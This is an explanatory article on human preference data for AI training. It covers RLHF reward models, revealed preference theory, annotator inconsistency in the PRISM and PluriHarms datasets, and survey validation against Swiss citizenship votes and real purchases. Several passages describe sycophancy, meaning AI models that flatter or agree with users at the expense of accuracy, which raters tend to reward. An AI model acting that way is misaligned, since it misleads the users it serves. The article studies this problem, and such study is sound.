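# Self-report and observed behavior as sources of human preference data for AI

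## What preference data is and what it means to endorse a choice on reflection

Preference data is a record of which AI outputs or other options people prefer. Developers use it to train chatbots, image generators and recommender systems, and to decide which version of a system to release. They mainly collect it either by asking people for self-reports, such as ratings, comparisons, survey answers and written instructions, or by recording observed behavior, such as choosing, buying, copying, lingering and returning. Economists, philosophers and survey researchers were arguing about how far to trust each source long before anyone trained a chatbot, and much of the useful evidence comes from their fields.

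Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether her landlord may keep her deposit to pay for repainting. The chatbot says he may not and drafts a letter demanding the money back. That answer can leave at least six different records.

| Method | What it records | Type of evidence | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | "4 out of 5" for the answer on its own | Self-report | At once |
| Comparison | She judges this answer better than an alternative draft | Self-report | At once |
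| Reaction | A thumbs-up under the answer | Self-report in content, by-product of use | At once, if she bothers |
| Copying | She copies a paragraph of the letter | Observed behavior | Minutes later |
| Diary | "Sent the letter. Relieved, but unsure about the legal part" | Self-report, one entry in a series over days or weeks | That evening |
| Log elicitation | "It never asked to see my lease," with the chat log in front of her | Self-report about a record of her own behavior | A week later |

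These categories overlap a little. A comparison counts as self-report because the person is answering a question, but some products show a user two answers and let her continue with the one she picks, which is closer to a real choice. Photo elicitation works like log elicitation, but with photographs instead of the log.

These records can conflict without anyone being careless or dishonest. The tenant gave the answer four points and copied the letter, but after her landlord replied citing a clause in the lease, she came to think the chatbot should have asked about the lease before drafting anything. A developer who has only her rating will train on the answer as a success, and one who has only her later comment will train on it as a failure.

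### From judgments to a reward

A developer can score a chess program by its wins and a coding model by whether its code passes the tests, but there is no such test for whether a letter is tactful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) developed in domains like this, where it is hard to design a reward by hand, as Manning's *The Nature of Preferences* explains. Lambert's *Lecture 8*, from a course on RLHF, adds that collecting judgments is practical because people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they could write it themselves.

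In the standard procedure, the developer samples two answers to the same prompt and asks a person which is better. The developer then uses many thousands of these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. The chatbot produces new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring answers more likely. No person sees most of these new answers. The reward model judges them in place of the raters, so the chatbot learns the reward model's errors.

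The link between comparisons and numbers is a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a person prefers A to B is the logistic function of the difference:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If A's reward is 1 point higher than B's, the probability that A is preferred is 1 / (1 + 0.368), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 points to every reward leaves these probabilities unchanged.

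In training, the developer starts from people's choices and uses the formula in reverse, searching for rewards that would have made those choices probable. The usual penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model assigned to the answer the person picked. When A's reward is 1 higher than B's, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if she picked B, so unexpected choices change the rewards more than expected ones do.

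A reaction has no second answer to compare with. The simplest yes/no version puts the reward itself into the logistic function:

P(thumbs-up for A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−r(A)))

A reward of 0 now means a 50% chance of a thumbs-up rather than a thumbs-down, a reward of 1 means 73%, and a reward of −1 means 27%. The level of the reward matters as well as the gaps between rewards, which makes the yes/no version more sensitive to who clicks. Lambert names another way to train on such one-bit labels, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which takes its formula from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people weigh gains and losses.

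Much of the information raters provide is lost before training. In Anthropic's early work on Claude, raters used an eight-point scale that ran from "A much better" to "B much better" and allowed no ties, while the public comparison site Chatbot Arena does allow them. Lambert reports that almost everyone reduces such answers to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, so a slight preference and a strong one get the same label. Ratings of single answers are mostly used as side information.

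Lambert also makes a more basic objection to representing preferences as a single number. The mathematical justification for doing so comes from a 1947 theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern, which holds only if preferences obey certain axioms. One of these is transitivity, which requires that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Real preferences drift during and after labeling, depend on framing, and can be circular on complicated questions. Suppose raters prefer a short letter to a polite one, a polite one to a thorough one, and a thorough one to a short one, each 73% of the time. No set of rewards can reproduce these preferences. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry model gives all three letters the same reward, so it predicts 50% for every pair instead of 73%.

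Even a perfect fit would show only that the reward model predicts what raters pick. Whether those picks are worth predicting is a separate, older question.

### When a choice is not a preference

Observed behavior can seem more reliable than self-report, because acting on a preference usually means giving something up. From the late 1930s, economists built revealed preference theory on a strong form of this idea. As *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* describes it, the theory starts with choices and treats a preference ordering as only a formal representation of them. Consistency becomes a property of the choices themselves, with no reference to motive.

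In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference*, the economist Amartya Sen (1973) argued against equating choice with preference. Lambert summarizes the objection as being that revealed preference theory is too thin. In a well-known example of Sen's, a dinner guest takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. Going by her choices alone, she prefers nothing to an apple and also prefers an apple to nothing. The contradiction disappears once we learn that she likes apples but thinks it rude to take the last one. A list of her choices doesn't include these reasons.

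A choice is also hard to interpret without knowing its purpose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether someone prefers a batch of wood to a crate of bricks depends on whether she wants to make a fire, a shelter or a sculpture. The log entry would be the same whether our tenant copied her paragraph to send it or to check with a second chatbot whether it was nonsense.

*Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (Frankfurt, 1971) describes people who are not at peace with what they do. In Frankfurt's terms, a first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a first-order desire. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves a person to act. Frankfurt's example of a second-order desire without a matching volition is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel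 their craving in order to understand it, but does not want to act on it.

Frankfurt describes two addicts who have the same physical condition and always give in to their desire for the drug. One, the unwilling addict, hates his addiction and fights it. He wants to act on his desire to abstain but never does. The other, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, has never considered which of his desires he wants to act on. A log of doses would look the same for both men. A recommender system that learned from that log would offer each of them more of the drug, which would help the unwilling addict do what he wishes he did not want to do.

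Frankfurt gives less support than people sometimes assume for treating the higher-order desire as the real preference, the one developers should look for. He allows that a person may form second-order volitions capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake, and that people can deceive themselves about their second-order desires as much as about their first-order ones. Pomona College course notes on his essay also include the question of whether second-order desires are always what a person really wants. For example, someone whose upbringing left her ashamed of reading novels might wish she didn't enjoy them, but the books on her shelves may be a better guide to her preferences than that wish.

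Economists draw the distinction in less metaphysical terms. In *How are Preferences Revealed?*, Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2008) contrast revealed preferences, the tastes that would make sense of a person's actions, with normative preferences, which reflect the person's actual interests. They accept that the two often coincide, and that a child's choice of chocolate ice cream over vanilla, for example, deserves respect. But they list five circumstances that make a gap likely, with evidence mostly from retirement saving.

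Passive choice is the most striking of these factors. At four companies that changed their enrollment rules, between 25% and 43% of employees had joined the savings plan six months after hire when they had to sign up, compared with between 86% and 96% when they were enrolled automatically and could opt out. It is unlikely that the new default made half the workforce want to save more. Complexity also matters, and participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower for every ten additional funds on a plan's menu. Limited personal experience is another factor, because workers get hardly any feedback on their retirement saving until it is too late to use it. Marketing leads investors to pay very different fees for index funds that hold nearly the same assets.

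The fifth circumstance, choice over time, is awkward because a person's choices contradict each other without any outside influence. In an example from Beshears and colleagues, a task takes 4 units of effort on the day and brings 6 units of benefit one period later. The person counts anything that happens now at full value and anything later at half. In advance, the effort and the benefit both lie in the future, so the task is worth −2 + 3 = +1, and she plans to do it. On the day, it is worth −4 + 3 = −1, and she doesn't. Her plan and her conduct reveal opposite preferences, and more observation of the same kind won't show which one to honor.

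### Approval after time, information and a second look

Reflective endorsement is a person's approval of a choice or output after she has had time, relevant information and a chance to reconsider. It differs from a normative preference in the economists' sense, because someone can think carefully and still approve of what harms her. It is also more than a second-order volition, which may be a passing whim. The notion is modest, and its advantage is that researchers can approximate it.

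They do so by checking a measure against an outcome that serves as a yardstick. Four yardsticks recur in the research, and they measure different things.

The most intuitive form of endorsement on reflection is a verdict given after the person knows the consequences. The tenant judges the letter again once the landlord has replied. She now has information she lacked when she gave it four points, but her verdict also mixes the quality of the advice with the landlord's temper, which can make a careful letter fail or a sloppy one work.

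Researchers can also show people that their judgments conflict and ask which they want to keep, as in experiments on lottery choices. They don't have to wait or rely on an outside event to do this. But people may revise their judgments to look consistent, or pick whichever answer the experimenter's explanation seems to favor.

Asking people what they would ideally want is even easier. Beshears and colleagues report that 70% of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and that 41% had stopped for at least a day in the previous year but then failed. Those attempts took effort, which is evidence that the stated wish was sincere. At one company, two-thirds of survey respondents said they were saving too little, and a third of those planned to raise their contributions within two months, but almost none did. Their stated plans were nearly worthless as a forecast of behavior, but may have been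 quite good evidence that the workers did not approve of their own saving rate.

Repeat choice relies on behavior instead. Beshears and colleagues call its long-run form asymptotic choice and argue that experienced people's choices deserve more weight than beginners' choices. Their best example is credit cards, where new account holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee cuts the chance of paying it again the next month by a third. Hardly anyone pays a late fee because they value paying late. They make the mistake, feel its effects, and learn to avoid it. But the argument holds only when feedback arrives quickly and the person can act on it. Frankfurt's unwilling addict makes the same choice more regularly than almost anyone, and it would be wrong to read that as endorsement. A user who returns to an app every day might resemble either the experienced cardholder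 or the addict.

Three of the four yardsticks are themselves self-reports, so using them to check whether people's statements reliably show what they want looks circular.

A later statement differs from a first rating in its timing and in the information behind it. The tenant knew about the lease clause when commenting on the chat log, but not when clicking four out of five. Beshears and colleagues make a related case for giving self-reports some weight. Their strongest point is that self-reports can be collected when the relevant behavior can't be observed. An economist can observe what a diner orders only in the restaurant, but can ask her four hours earlier how many courses she means to eat. Beshears and colleagues also point out that people sometimes both act and talk to impress others, so this motive is a reason to doubt behavior as well as self-reports.

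This reply works for mistakes that come from haste or missing facts, but much less well for mistakes that a person tends to repeat. If the chatbot's warm tone persuaded the tenant on Monday, it may persuade her again when she rereads the log. Giving someone a fact also doesn't guarantee an informed judgment. In one experiment that Beshears and colleagues cite, a two-page survey taught employees to take advantage of their employer's matching contributions, but those outside the plan still did not enroll and so gave up free money.

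AI developers could sensibly borrow their policy for governments, under which officials would give advice only where several different measures of what people want tend to agree. A developer could reasonably train on a letter that the tenant rated highly, sent, and still defended after the landlord's reply, but should look more closely at one she rated highly and later regretted before turning it into a reward.

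### Three ways for a measure to go wrong

Reliability is the extent to which a measure gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. Suppose a rater compares the same two letters on Monday and on Thursday. If her answer flips, at least one of the two labels does not reflect a stable preference. Some flipping is expected under the Bradley-Terry model. If she has a 73% chance of picking letter A each day and her choices are independent, she picks A twice with probability 0.533 and B twice with probability 0.073. She therefore agrees with herself only about 61% of the time, compared with 50% for coin-flipping. Low self-agreement is expected on close pairs, but would be a concern on pairs where one answer is plainly better.

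Validity is how well a measure captures what it is meant to capture. A rater who always picks the longer letter will agree with herself every time, but she may be useless at judging which letter gets deposits back. The validity problem that worries developers most is sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. It led OpenAI to withdraw an April 2025 update to ChatGPT. People may consistently like flattery, and if they do, more ratings will give a more precise estimate of how much they like it but won't make the ratings more valid.

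Selection bias is distortion caused by differences between the people or moments recorded in the data and those left out. Suppose 1,000 people read an answer and 700 of them like it. If 2% of the satisfied readers click thumbs-up and 10% of the dissatisfied readers click thumbs-down, the developer receives 14 thumbs-up and 30 thumbs-down. That is an approval rate of 32% for an answer that 70% of readers liked. The yes/no formula then gives a reward of −0.76 instead of the correct +0.85.

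If clicking habits are the same for every answer, that error lowers each reward by the same 1.6 points and doesn't change the ranking. The ranking can change when habits differ. For example, another answer, on a topic that draws more talkative readers, might be liked by only 60% of them, with satisfied and dissatisfied readers both clicking 10% of the time. Its approval rate in the data would be 60%, which would rank it well above the better answer.

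Follow-up verdicts are also subject to selection bias. A tenant who lost her deposit and gave up on the chatbot is probably the least likely to return a week later to discuss the chat log, so a study that includes only users who return may overestimate how many endorse their choices.

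## Ratings by paid annotators: the PRISM and PluriHarms datasets

Paid annotators have to score every item they are given, which avoids the selection bias of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users volunteer. But they also have to score items they have no opinion about, and those scores look like all the others in the data. In two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, the same person sometimes rated the same or nearly the same text more than once, so researchers can test the reliability of the scores by checking whether they match. Nobody went back to ask the annotators which score they stood by.

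### What the annotators did

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 crowdworkers, born in 75 countries, to talk to 21 language models in late 2023. The annotators first answered a survey about what they wanted from AI and were then asked to hold six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about their values and two about something controversial. They typed an opening message, saw up to four answers from different models, and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that annotators would not anchor on their earlier scores. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two answers per turn. Each annotator worked for about 70 minutes at £9 an hour, and together they produced 68,371 ratings.

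Kirk and colleagues gave annotators no guidelines on what makes an answer good, because they wanted people's own opinions. They preferred a slider to simple comparisons partly because it shows how strongly someone prefers an answer. They acknowledge that the slider is harder to use and adds noise to each person's scores.

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 American crowdworkers rated requests to an AI assistant rather than answers. Each person read all 150 requests in random order and scored from 0 to 100 how harmful a helpful, accurate reply would be. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and one about trafficking children marked the top.

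A language model wrote these requests by turning each of 5,692 seed prompts into 11 versions, ranging from harmless to plainly harmful. An algorithm then picked the final 150, taking at most two from any seed and deliberately oversampling the middle of the range. So two PluriHarms requests that look alike may be versions of the same seed prompt that Li and colleagues meant to differ in harm.

### Scores that do not match

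In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed both datasets to argue that annotators' responses often do not reflect genuine preferences. They turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and paired prompts with similar embeddings that the same person had rated. On a similarity measure where 1 means identical, they required at least 0.9 in PRISM but accepted 0.7 in PluriHarms, where nobody rated the same request twice. They counted a pair as inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more, roughly one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's scores.

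By this count, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 pairs in PluriHarms (36%) were inconsistent, but neither percentage can be treated as an error rate.

In PRISM, 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical answers. In the other 71, the annotator was scoring two different answers, and her job was to tell answers apart. A robustness check at the same 0.9 threshold also lists 43,933 PRISM pairs, 55% of them inconsistent, instead of 683. The larger pool may include different models' answers to one prompt, but Ghafouri and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy.

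The 673 PluriHarms observations come from just seven pairs of requests, each rated by up to 100 people. Ghafouri and colleagues judged three of these pairs equivalent in meaning. In each of the other four, they judged one request to be worse, for example because it asked for a more graphic description of children torturing a cat. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" gaps, the annotator scored the worse request clearly higher, which Ghafouri and colleagues class as consistent in their appendix.

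Their stricter count, which is more informative, includes 47 gaps of more than 30 points between equivalent requests and 31 cases where someone scored the milder request more than 15 points above the worse one. Together they make up 78 of 673 observations, or 11.6%. The most extreme annotator gave 100 to one request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another.

### Answering without an opinion

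Ghafouri and colleagues draw their explanation from survey research. The political scientist Philip Converse (1964) found that people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly correlated on several issues. Many people seemed to have no stable opinion for the survey to measure. Researchers call answers given without such an opinion non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Adding an "I don't know" option to a survey changes the distribution of answers a great deal.

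The psychologist Paul Slovic (1995) described a different problem: people may care about a matter but form a preference only when someone asks. They use whatever considerations come to mind, which depend partly on how the question is worded. For example, more people choose a treatment when they are told it has a 90% survival rate than when they are told it has a 10% mortality rate. Someone may also choose A over B and then rate B higher.

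A developer should drop non-attitudes, because they contain no information about what the person values. Constructed preferences contain some, so the developer should ask a better question and interpret the answer with caution. Ghafouri and colleagues add two more categories: measurement artifacts, where the annotator misread the task or was not paying attention, and genuine preferences, which may still be unsettled.

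They applied this scheme to 44 inconsistent PRISM cases in which the prompt, the answer and the model were all identical.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores from one annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | "Hello", answered with a greeting and an offer of help | 10, 50 and 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer on whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87 and 54 |
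| Measurement artifact | 4 | An answer that only repeated the user's message | 47 and 1 |
| Genuine, unsettled preference | 1 | Agreement that a person who leads an insurrection is not a good person | 63 and 85 |

An annotator might give the greeting a score of 100 because nothing is wrong with it, or 50 because it is unremarkable, but a score of 10 is hard to explain.

The percentages are much weaker evidence. These 44 cases are in the table because their scores differed by at least 15 points, so they don't show that 57% of ratings, or even 57% of ratings of greetings, are non-attitudes. Ghafouri and colleagues say that the sample gives no base rate. To estimate one, they would also need to count the identical exchanges that received matching scores.

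The sorting is also partly circular. Among other things, they coded whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about the content of each case. They coded this as implausible for greetings, and all 18 cases with generic content were classified as non-attitudes. They say that content influenced the classification but did not determine it, though they concede that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce the same scores.

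Ghafouri and colleagues also describe the repeated scores as coming from separate occasions, which may be wrong for many of the cases. After the opening turn, PRISM showed two answers from the same model, and two short answers can easily be identical. Some of the examples are remarks from the middle of a conversation, such as "Do you want to change the topic?", that few people would type twice. If both copies were on the screen together, the annotator did not change her mind over time, and she may have scored one and ignored the other. Four of the nine PRISM examples that they print include a score of exactly 50, the score an untouched slider would give if it started in the middle.

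### Does averaging fix it?

The Bradley-Terry formula allows for noise, and a developer who collects enough judgments can average out random slips. But Ghafouri and colleagues argue that some errors depend on the wording, and collecting more ratings of the same wording won't remove those. They do think training on a weak preference can be defensible, as when an annotator prefers A in 75% of contexts.

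Their PluriHarms pairs include an example of each. For two questions about finding weaknesses in a closed-source app, 22% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the differences mostly cancelled out in the averages, which were 48.2 and 49.3. For the two reactor requests, 24% of annotators had gaps that large, and the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. With 91 people rating both, random noise should have nearly cancelled out, so something about the second request made people as a group judge it less harmful. It may have been the wording, which presents the goal as maximizing power output. But annotators may also have seen a real difference that Ghafouri and colleagues did not, and only one researcher judged which pairs were equivalent.

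Carelessness among annotators, another possible objection, probably explains only a minority of the large gaps on the technical requests. The third equivalent pair, two harmless questions about where Goldman Sachs executives studied, provides a rough estimate of the rate of inattention. Only 5% of annotators scored those questions more than 30 points apart. This supports the reply from Ghafouri and colleagues that inconsistency varies with content and wording and persists among people who pass attention checks.

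Their most quoted result is that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of prompts. This does not rest on the 15-point gaps at all. Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each annotator and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of her scores within the theme / average variance of random sets of her scores

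A ratio of 1 means that her privacy scores vary as much as a random set of her scores, and a lower ratio means that they cluster. For each prompt they then repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority verdict, using a score of 50 as the cutoff. Compared with draws from all annotators, drawing only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, or 11%. Drawing only from the less consistent half changed it on 11 prompts. The two add up to 28 prompts, or 18.7%, which appears to be how the headline figure was calculated, although only the first comparison involves removing inconsistent annotators. Verdicts are also easy to flip in PluriHarms, since Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of its prompts from the middle three of 11 harm levels.

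The ratio is a doubtful measure of consistency because a privacy theme can contain both innocent and invasive questions. An annotator who correctly scores the innocent ones low and the invasive ones high gets a higher ratio, and so counts as less consistent, than one who gives everything about privacy an 80. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the low-ratio half scored requests 13 points more harmful on average, and they take this as evidence that unstable judgments are biased toward permissiveness. It could equally mean that people who react to the topic are stricter than people who react to the particular request.

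Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that even a good measure of consistency would test only reliability. In their example, one person may consistently read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. They also leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency produces better reward models.

Their practical advice does not depend on the headline numbers. They suggest repeating at least 5% of each annotator's items, far enough apart that she won't remember her earlier score. Repeating 5% would add about $250 to a $5,000 job with 10,000 ratings. That seems cheap for a measure of how often people agree with themselves, which can't be calculated from most preference datasets.

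### Ratings against comparisons

If people form some of their preferences while answering questions, the format of the question should matter too. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) tested this in *Peering Through Preferences* with answers from Alpaca-7B, a small chatbot. They had people score single answers from 1 to 7 and, separately, choose between pairs of the same answers or call them equal. They then converted the scores into choices, counting an answer scored 5 as preferred to one scored 4. The converted scores differed from the direct choices on 58% of 500 pairs.

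That figure overstates the conflict because it counts a tie in one format and a preference in the other as a disagreement. Ties are common when about 80% of the scores on a seven-point scale are above 4. Annotators also disagreed with each other within a single format. Bansal and colleagues compared one annotator's choices with the majority of three others and found only 62.7% agreement, even with half credit when just one side called a tie.

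Their more worrying result is that the evaluation format affected how much each reward model appeared to help. They trained one reward model on scores and another on comparisons, using judgments from GPT-3.5-Turbo because human judgments were too expensive to collect in bulk. Each reward model then picked the best of several Alpaca answers. When people evaluated the results by comparison, the version trained on comparisons improved on plain Alpaca's win rate by 11.2 percentage points and the version trained on scores by 5.3. When people evaluated by scoring, the clear advantage for comparisons disappeared. The version trained on comparisons gained 4 points and the version trained on scores gained 5, a difference too small to mean much. A developer who uses one format for both training and testing may therefore overestimate the improvement.

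Later work found better agreement. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 of the PRISM annotators in 2025. Each talked to four models side by side without knowing which was which, then ranked them, rated them from 0 to 100 and said how much they would pay for each. The top-rated model was also the top-ranked one 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Ratings matched willingness to pay 72.3% of the time, although the payments were hypothetical. People's stated preferences matched the model they wrote to first or wrote to most only about 30% to 39% of the time.

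Looking at pairs of models gives a fairer comparison with the 2023 figure. Kirk and colleagues report a rank correlation of 0.57 between ratings and rankings, calculated as the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. Excluding ties, about 78% of pairs are in the same order and 22% are in the opposite order. The improvement is probably due largely to the study's design, in which participants judged whole conversations, gave both answers in one sitting, and used a finer scale that produces fewer ties.

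Ratings and rankings can agree without being valid, because the same fault can improve a model's results in both. In *PRISM-X*, more sycophantic models received higher ratings and were more likely to rank first, even after controlling for answer length. Each extra point on a ten-point sycophancy scale was associated with a rating 2.25 points higher.

People's general statements changed little in two years. When Kirk and colleagues showed participants the instructions for AI that the participants had written in 2023, 92% agreed that these still reflected their preferences, though 47% made edits when given the chance. This agreement is the nearest thing to reflective endorsement in the PRISM studies, but agreeing with one's own words takes little effort. Stable principles also don't necessarily predict scores. In the original PRISM data, what people called important in the survey correlated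 only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing particular answers.

### Interfaces that change what people report

An annotator's answer also depends on how she interprets the question. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues studied this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using a simple driving game in which people compare two short clips of a car. The car loses 1 point per move, gains 1 per coin and gains 50 for reaching a goal.

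Suppose both clips last three moves and end before the goal. In clip A the car drives away from the goal and collects two coins, for a total of −1. In clip B it drives straight toward the goal and collects nothing, for a total of −3. Someone who compares the points earned puts A ahead by 2, and the logistic formula gives an 88% chance that she prefers A. But the detour in A takes six moves, three out and three back, to gain two coins, so A is 4 points worse than the best route, which B follows. Someone who wants the same things from the car but compares the quality of the driving has only a 2% chance of preferring A.

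An algorithm that makes the wrong assumption about how people compare options will learn the wrong reward. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to make people's answers fit the algorithm's formula, instead of the usual approach of looking for a formula that describes people better. They showed some participants the relevant totals and trained others to judge by one of two standards. Both methods brought answers close to whichever standard the researchers had chosen, but a real project could not show the totals because it would have to know the reward already. Rewording the question had smaller effects, which were significant only in some settings. For one of the standards, training did not carry over to a new task, perhaps because applying the standard there was too tiring.

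The game has fixed scoring rules, so the researchers could hold the goal constant and be sure that only the reporting had changed. There are no such rules for writing a tactful letter, and an annotator who has learned to answer in the approved way may just be easier to model. In most chatbot training, people also judge single answers, where these two standards differ little. But chatbot annotators can also answer a different question from the one the developer had in mind. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and others in which people who knew that their responses would train an AI sometimes overrode their own judgments to teach it the norms they thought it should have.

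## Survey answers checked against Swiss votes and real purchases

The annotators for PRISM and PluriHarms never had to act on their scores. Political scientists, sociologists and economists have tested whether answers given under such conditions match what people do when they actually vote, pay for something or invite an applicant to a job interview.

### The citizenship votes

Until 2003, some Swiss municipalities held referendums on individual applications for citizenship. Voters received a leaflet that briefly described each applicant's age, sex, country of origin, education, language skills and integration. They accepted or rejected each person in a secret ballot, and anyone with more yes than no votes became Swiss.

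These votes are unusually good for testing a survey because researchers know what the voters had read. When a shopper buys a car, it is hard to tell whether they chose it for the price or the color. So in *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) gave the leaflets' attributes to invented applicants and asked citizens of the same municipalities to decide on them. In 2014 they recruited 1,979 people by telephone from a random sample and gave each ten tasks online. Their main analysis used respondents aged 30 or over who said they had voted in the referendums.

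Respondents saw one of five formats, assigned at random. A vignette describes the applicant in a short paragraph, much as the leaflets did. A conjoint puts the same attributes in a table that looks like a CV. Each had a single version, with one applicant per screen, and a paired version, with two. In these four formats, respondents accepted or rejected each applicant separately, so they could accept both applicants in a pair or neither. In the fifth format, a paired conjoint with a forced choice, they had to pick one of the two.

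Because a computer drew the attributes at random, the invented Turkish applicants were on average as old and as well educated as the invented Dutch ones. The effect of coming from Turkey is therefore roughly the difference between two rejection rates. If respondents rejected 32% of the Turkish applicants and 15% of the Dutch ones, the effect would be 17 percentage points. Hainmueller and colleagues estimated all the effects together by least squares, which finds the numbers that best fit

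rejection rate = baseline + effect of origin + effect of education + effects of the other attributes

Each effect is relative to a reference category, which for origin was the Netherlands. The researchers fitted the same equation to the real votes and compared the resulting 21 effects with the 21 from each survey format.

Applicants' origin had the largest effect on the real votes. Voters rejected applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia 15 to 19 points more often than otherwise similar Dutch applicants, while a high level of education lowered rejection by only about 3 points. The paired conjoint reproduced this origin penalty almost exactly, but the paired vignette underestimated it by 5 to 8 points. In the single conjoint, Croatian applicants did no worse than Dutch ones, and in the single vignette no origin effect was distinguishable from zero. Single vignettes are probably the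 most common of these formats in the social sciences, and a researcher who used only them would have missed the largest influence on the votes.

| Format | Average error (points) | Largest error (points) | Correlation with real votes | Accepted every applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired conjoint | 2 | 9 | 0.44 | 56% |
| Paired vignette | 3 | 15 | 0.29 | 63% |
| Paired conjoint, forced choice | 4 | 21 | 0.34 | Not possible |
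| Single vignette | 4 | 17 | 0.26 | 72% |
| Single conjoint | 5 | 19 | 0.29 | 70% |
| Forced choice, university sample | 7 | 28 | 0.13 | Not possible |

Each correlation is between a format's predictions for the real applicants and the share of voters who rejected each one. The 0.44 is better than it looks, because even an equation fitted to the votes themselves reaches only 0.58.

The single vignette's poor performance is odd because it was the closest copy of the leaflets. Hainmueller and colleagues think that pairs made people pay more attention. Someone who accepts everybody to get through the survey shows no origin penalty and pulls the average toward zero. If 56% of respondents do this, an overall penalty of 17 points requires a penalty of about 39 points among the rest. If 72% do it and the others don't change, the overall penalty falls to about 11 points. That drop is probably too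 small to account for all of the single vignette's error.

The evidence on attention is also weaker than it looks. Respondents in the paired formats judged 20 applicants instead of 10, so they had twice as many chances to reject somebody. They spent about 60% more time on the tasks, but that was less time per applicant. Some of those who accepted everyone may also have sincerely wanted to.

The university sample did worst by a wide margin. Students and staff at a large public university in Zurich answered the forced-choice version and did not penalize applicants from Turkey or Yugoslavia, but penalized Germans by 10 points and Austrians by 8. They may have described their own views accurately, but they were a different population from the people who had voted.

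Even the best format, the paired conjoint, implied a rejection rate of about 21%, when voters actually rejected 37% of applicants. It did identify what made voters more or less likely to reject someone.

### What people say they would pay

Economists have studied the same kind of generosity with money. They usually measure hypothetical bias as the gap between what people say they would pay for something and what they actually pay.

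Buyers have good reason to name a low price, so measuring the real figure takes care. In one common method, the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak lottery, a participant states the most she would pay for a mug, say $8, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the price is $5, she has to buy the mug for $5, and if it is $9, she can't buy it. Her answer doesn't set the price, so she gains nothing by naming a lower figure, and if she names a higher one, she may have to buy the mug for more than it is worth to her.

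Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies that measured both hypothetical and real willingness to pay for the same product or service. On average, the hypothetical figure was 21% too high, so people who would really pay $10 said about $12.10. In 16 of the 115 comparisons, the hypothetical figure was lower than the real one.

The size of the bias depended on how researchers asked. In a direct question, people state the price they would pay. In an indirect one, they choose among products that differ in price and other features, usually in a conjoint study, and the researcher works out the price from their choices. For everyday goods, Schmidt and Bijmolt's model predicts that people overstate the price by 9% with direct questions and 19% with indirect ones. For specialty goods, which people go to great lengths to find, the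 predictions rise to 28% and 40%. Many marketing scholars nevertheless prefer indirect methods because they resemble shopping. The bias was also larger when the same people gave both the hypothetical and the real figure, and there was weaker evidence that it grew with the value of the product. Neither letting people try the product first nor paying them to take part made a clear difference.

Two of these results seem to contradict the Swiss study, where a conjoint performed best and students performed very badly. In the pricing studies, conjoints did worse than direct questions, and student-only samples had a smaller bias than others. But a price is an absolute level, and the Swiss conjoint also got the absolute level wrong. The pricing studies also compared students' answers with students' payments, whereas Hainmueller and colleagues compared the answers of students at a university with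 the votes of a municipality.

The real payments used to check survey answers can also vary with a study's design. In studies where participants practiced with mock auctions before the real one, the ratio of hypothetical to real amounts was about 20% higher, perhaps because practice taught people to bid less.

A simple remedy is "cheap talk", a short script before the questions that warns respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay and asks them to answer as if the money were real. Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga, in *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice Experiments*, reviewed 172 articles that printed their scripts. Twelve had tested whether the script worked, and only three found clearly that it did. They also cite a 2010 estimate that stated figures average three times real ones, so the 21% for the private goods Schmidt and Bijmolt studied may not apply to anything else.

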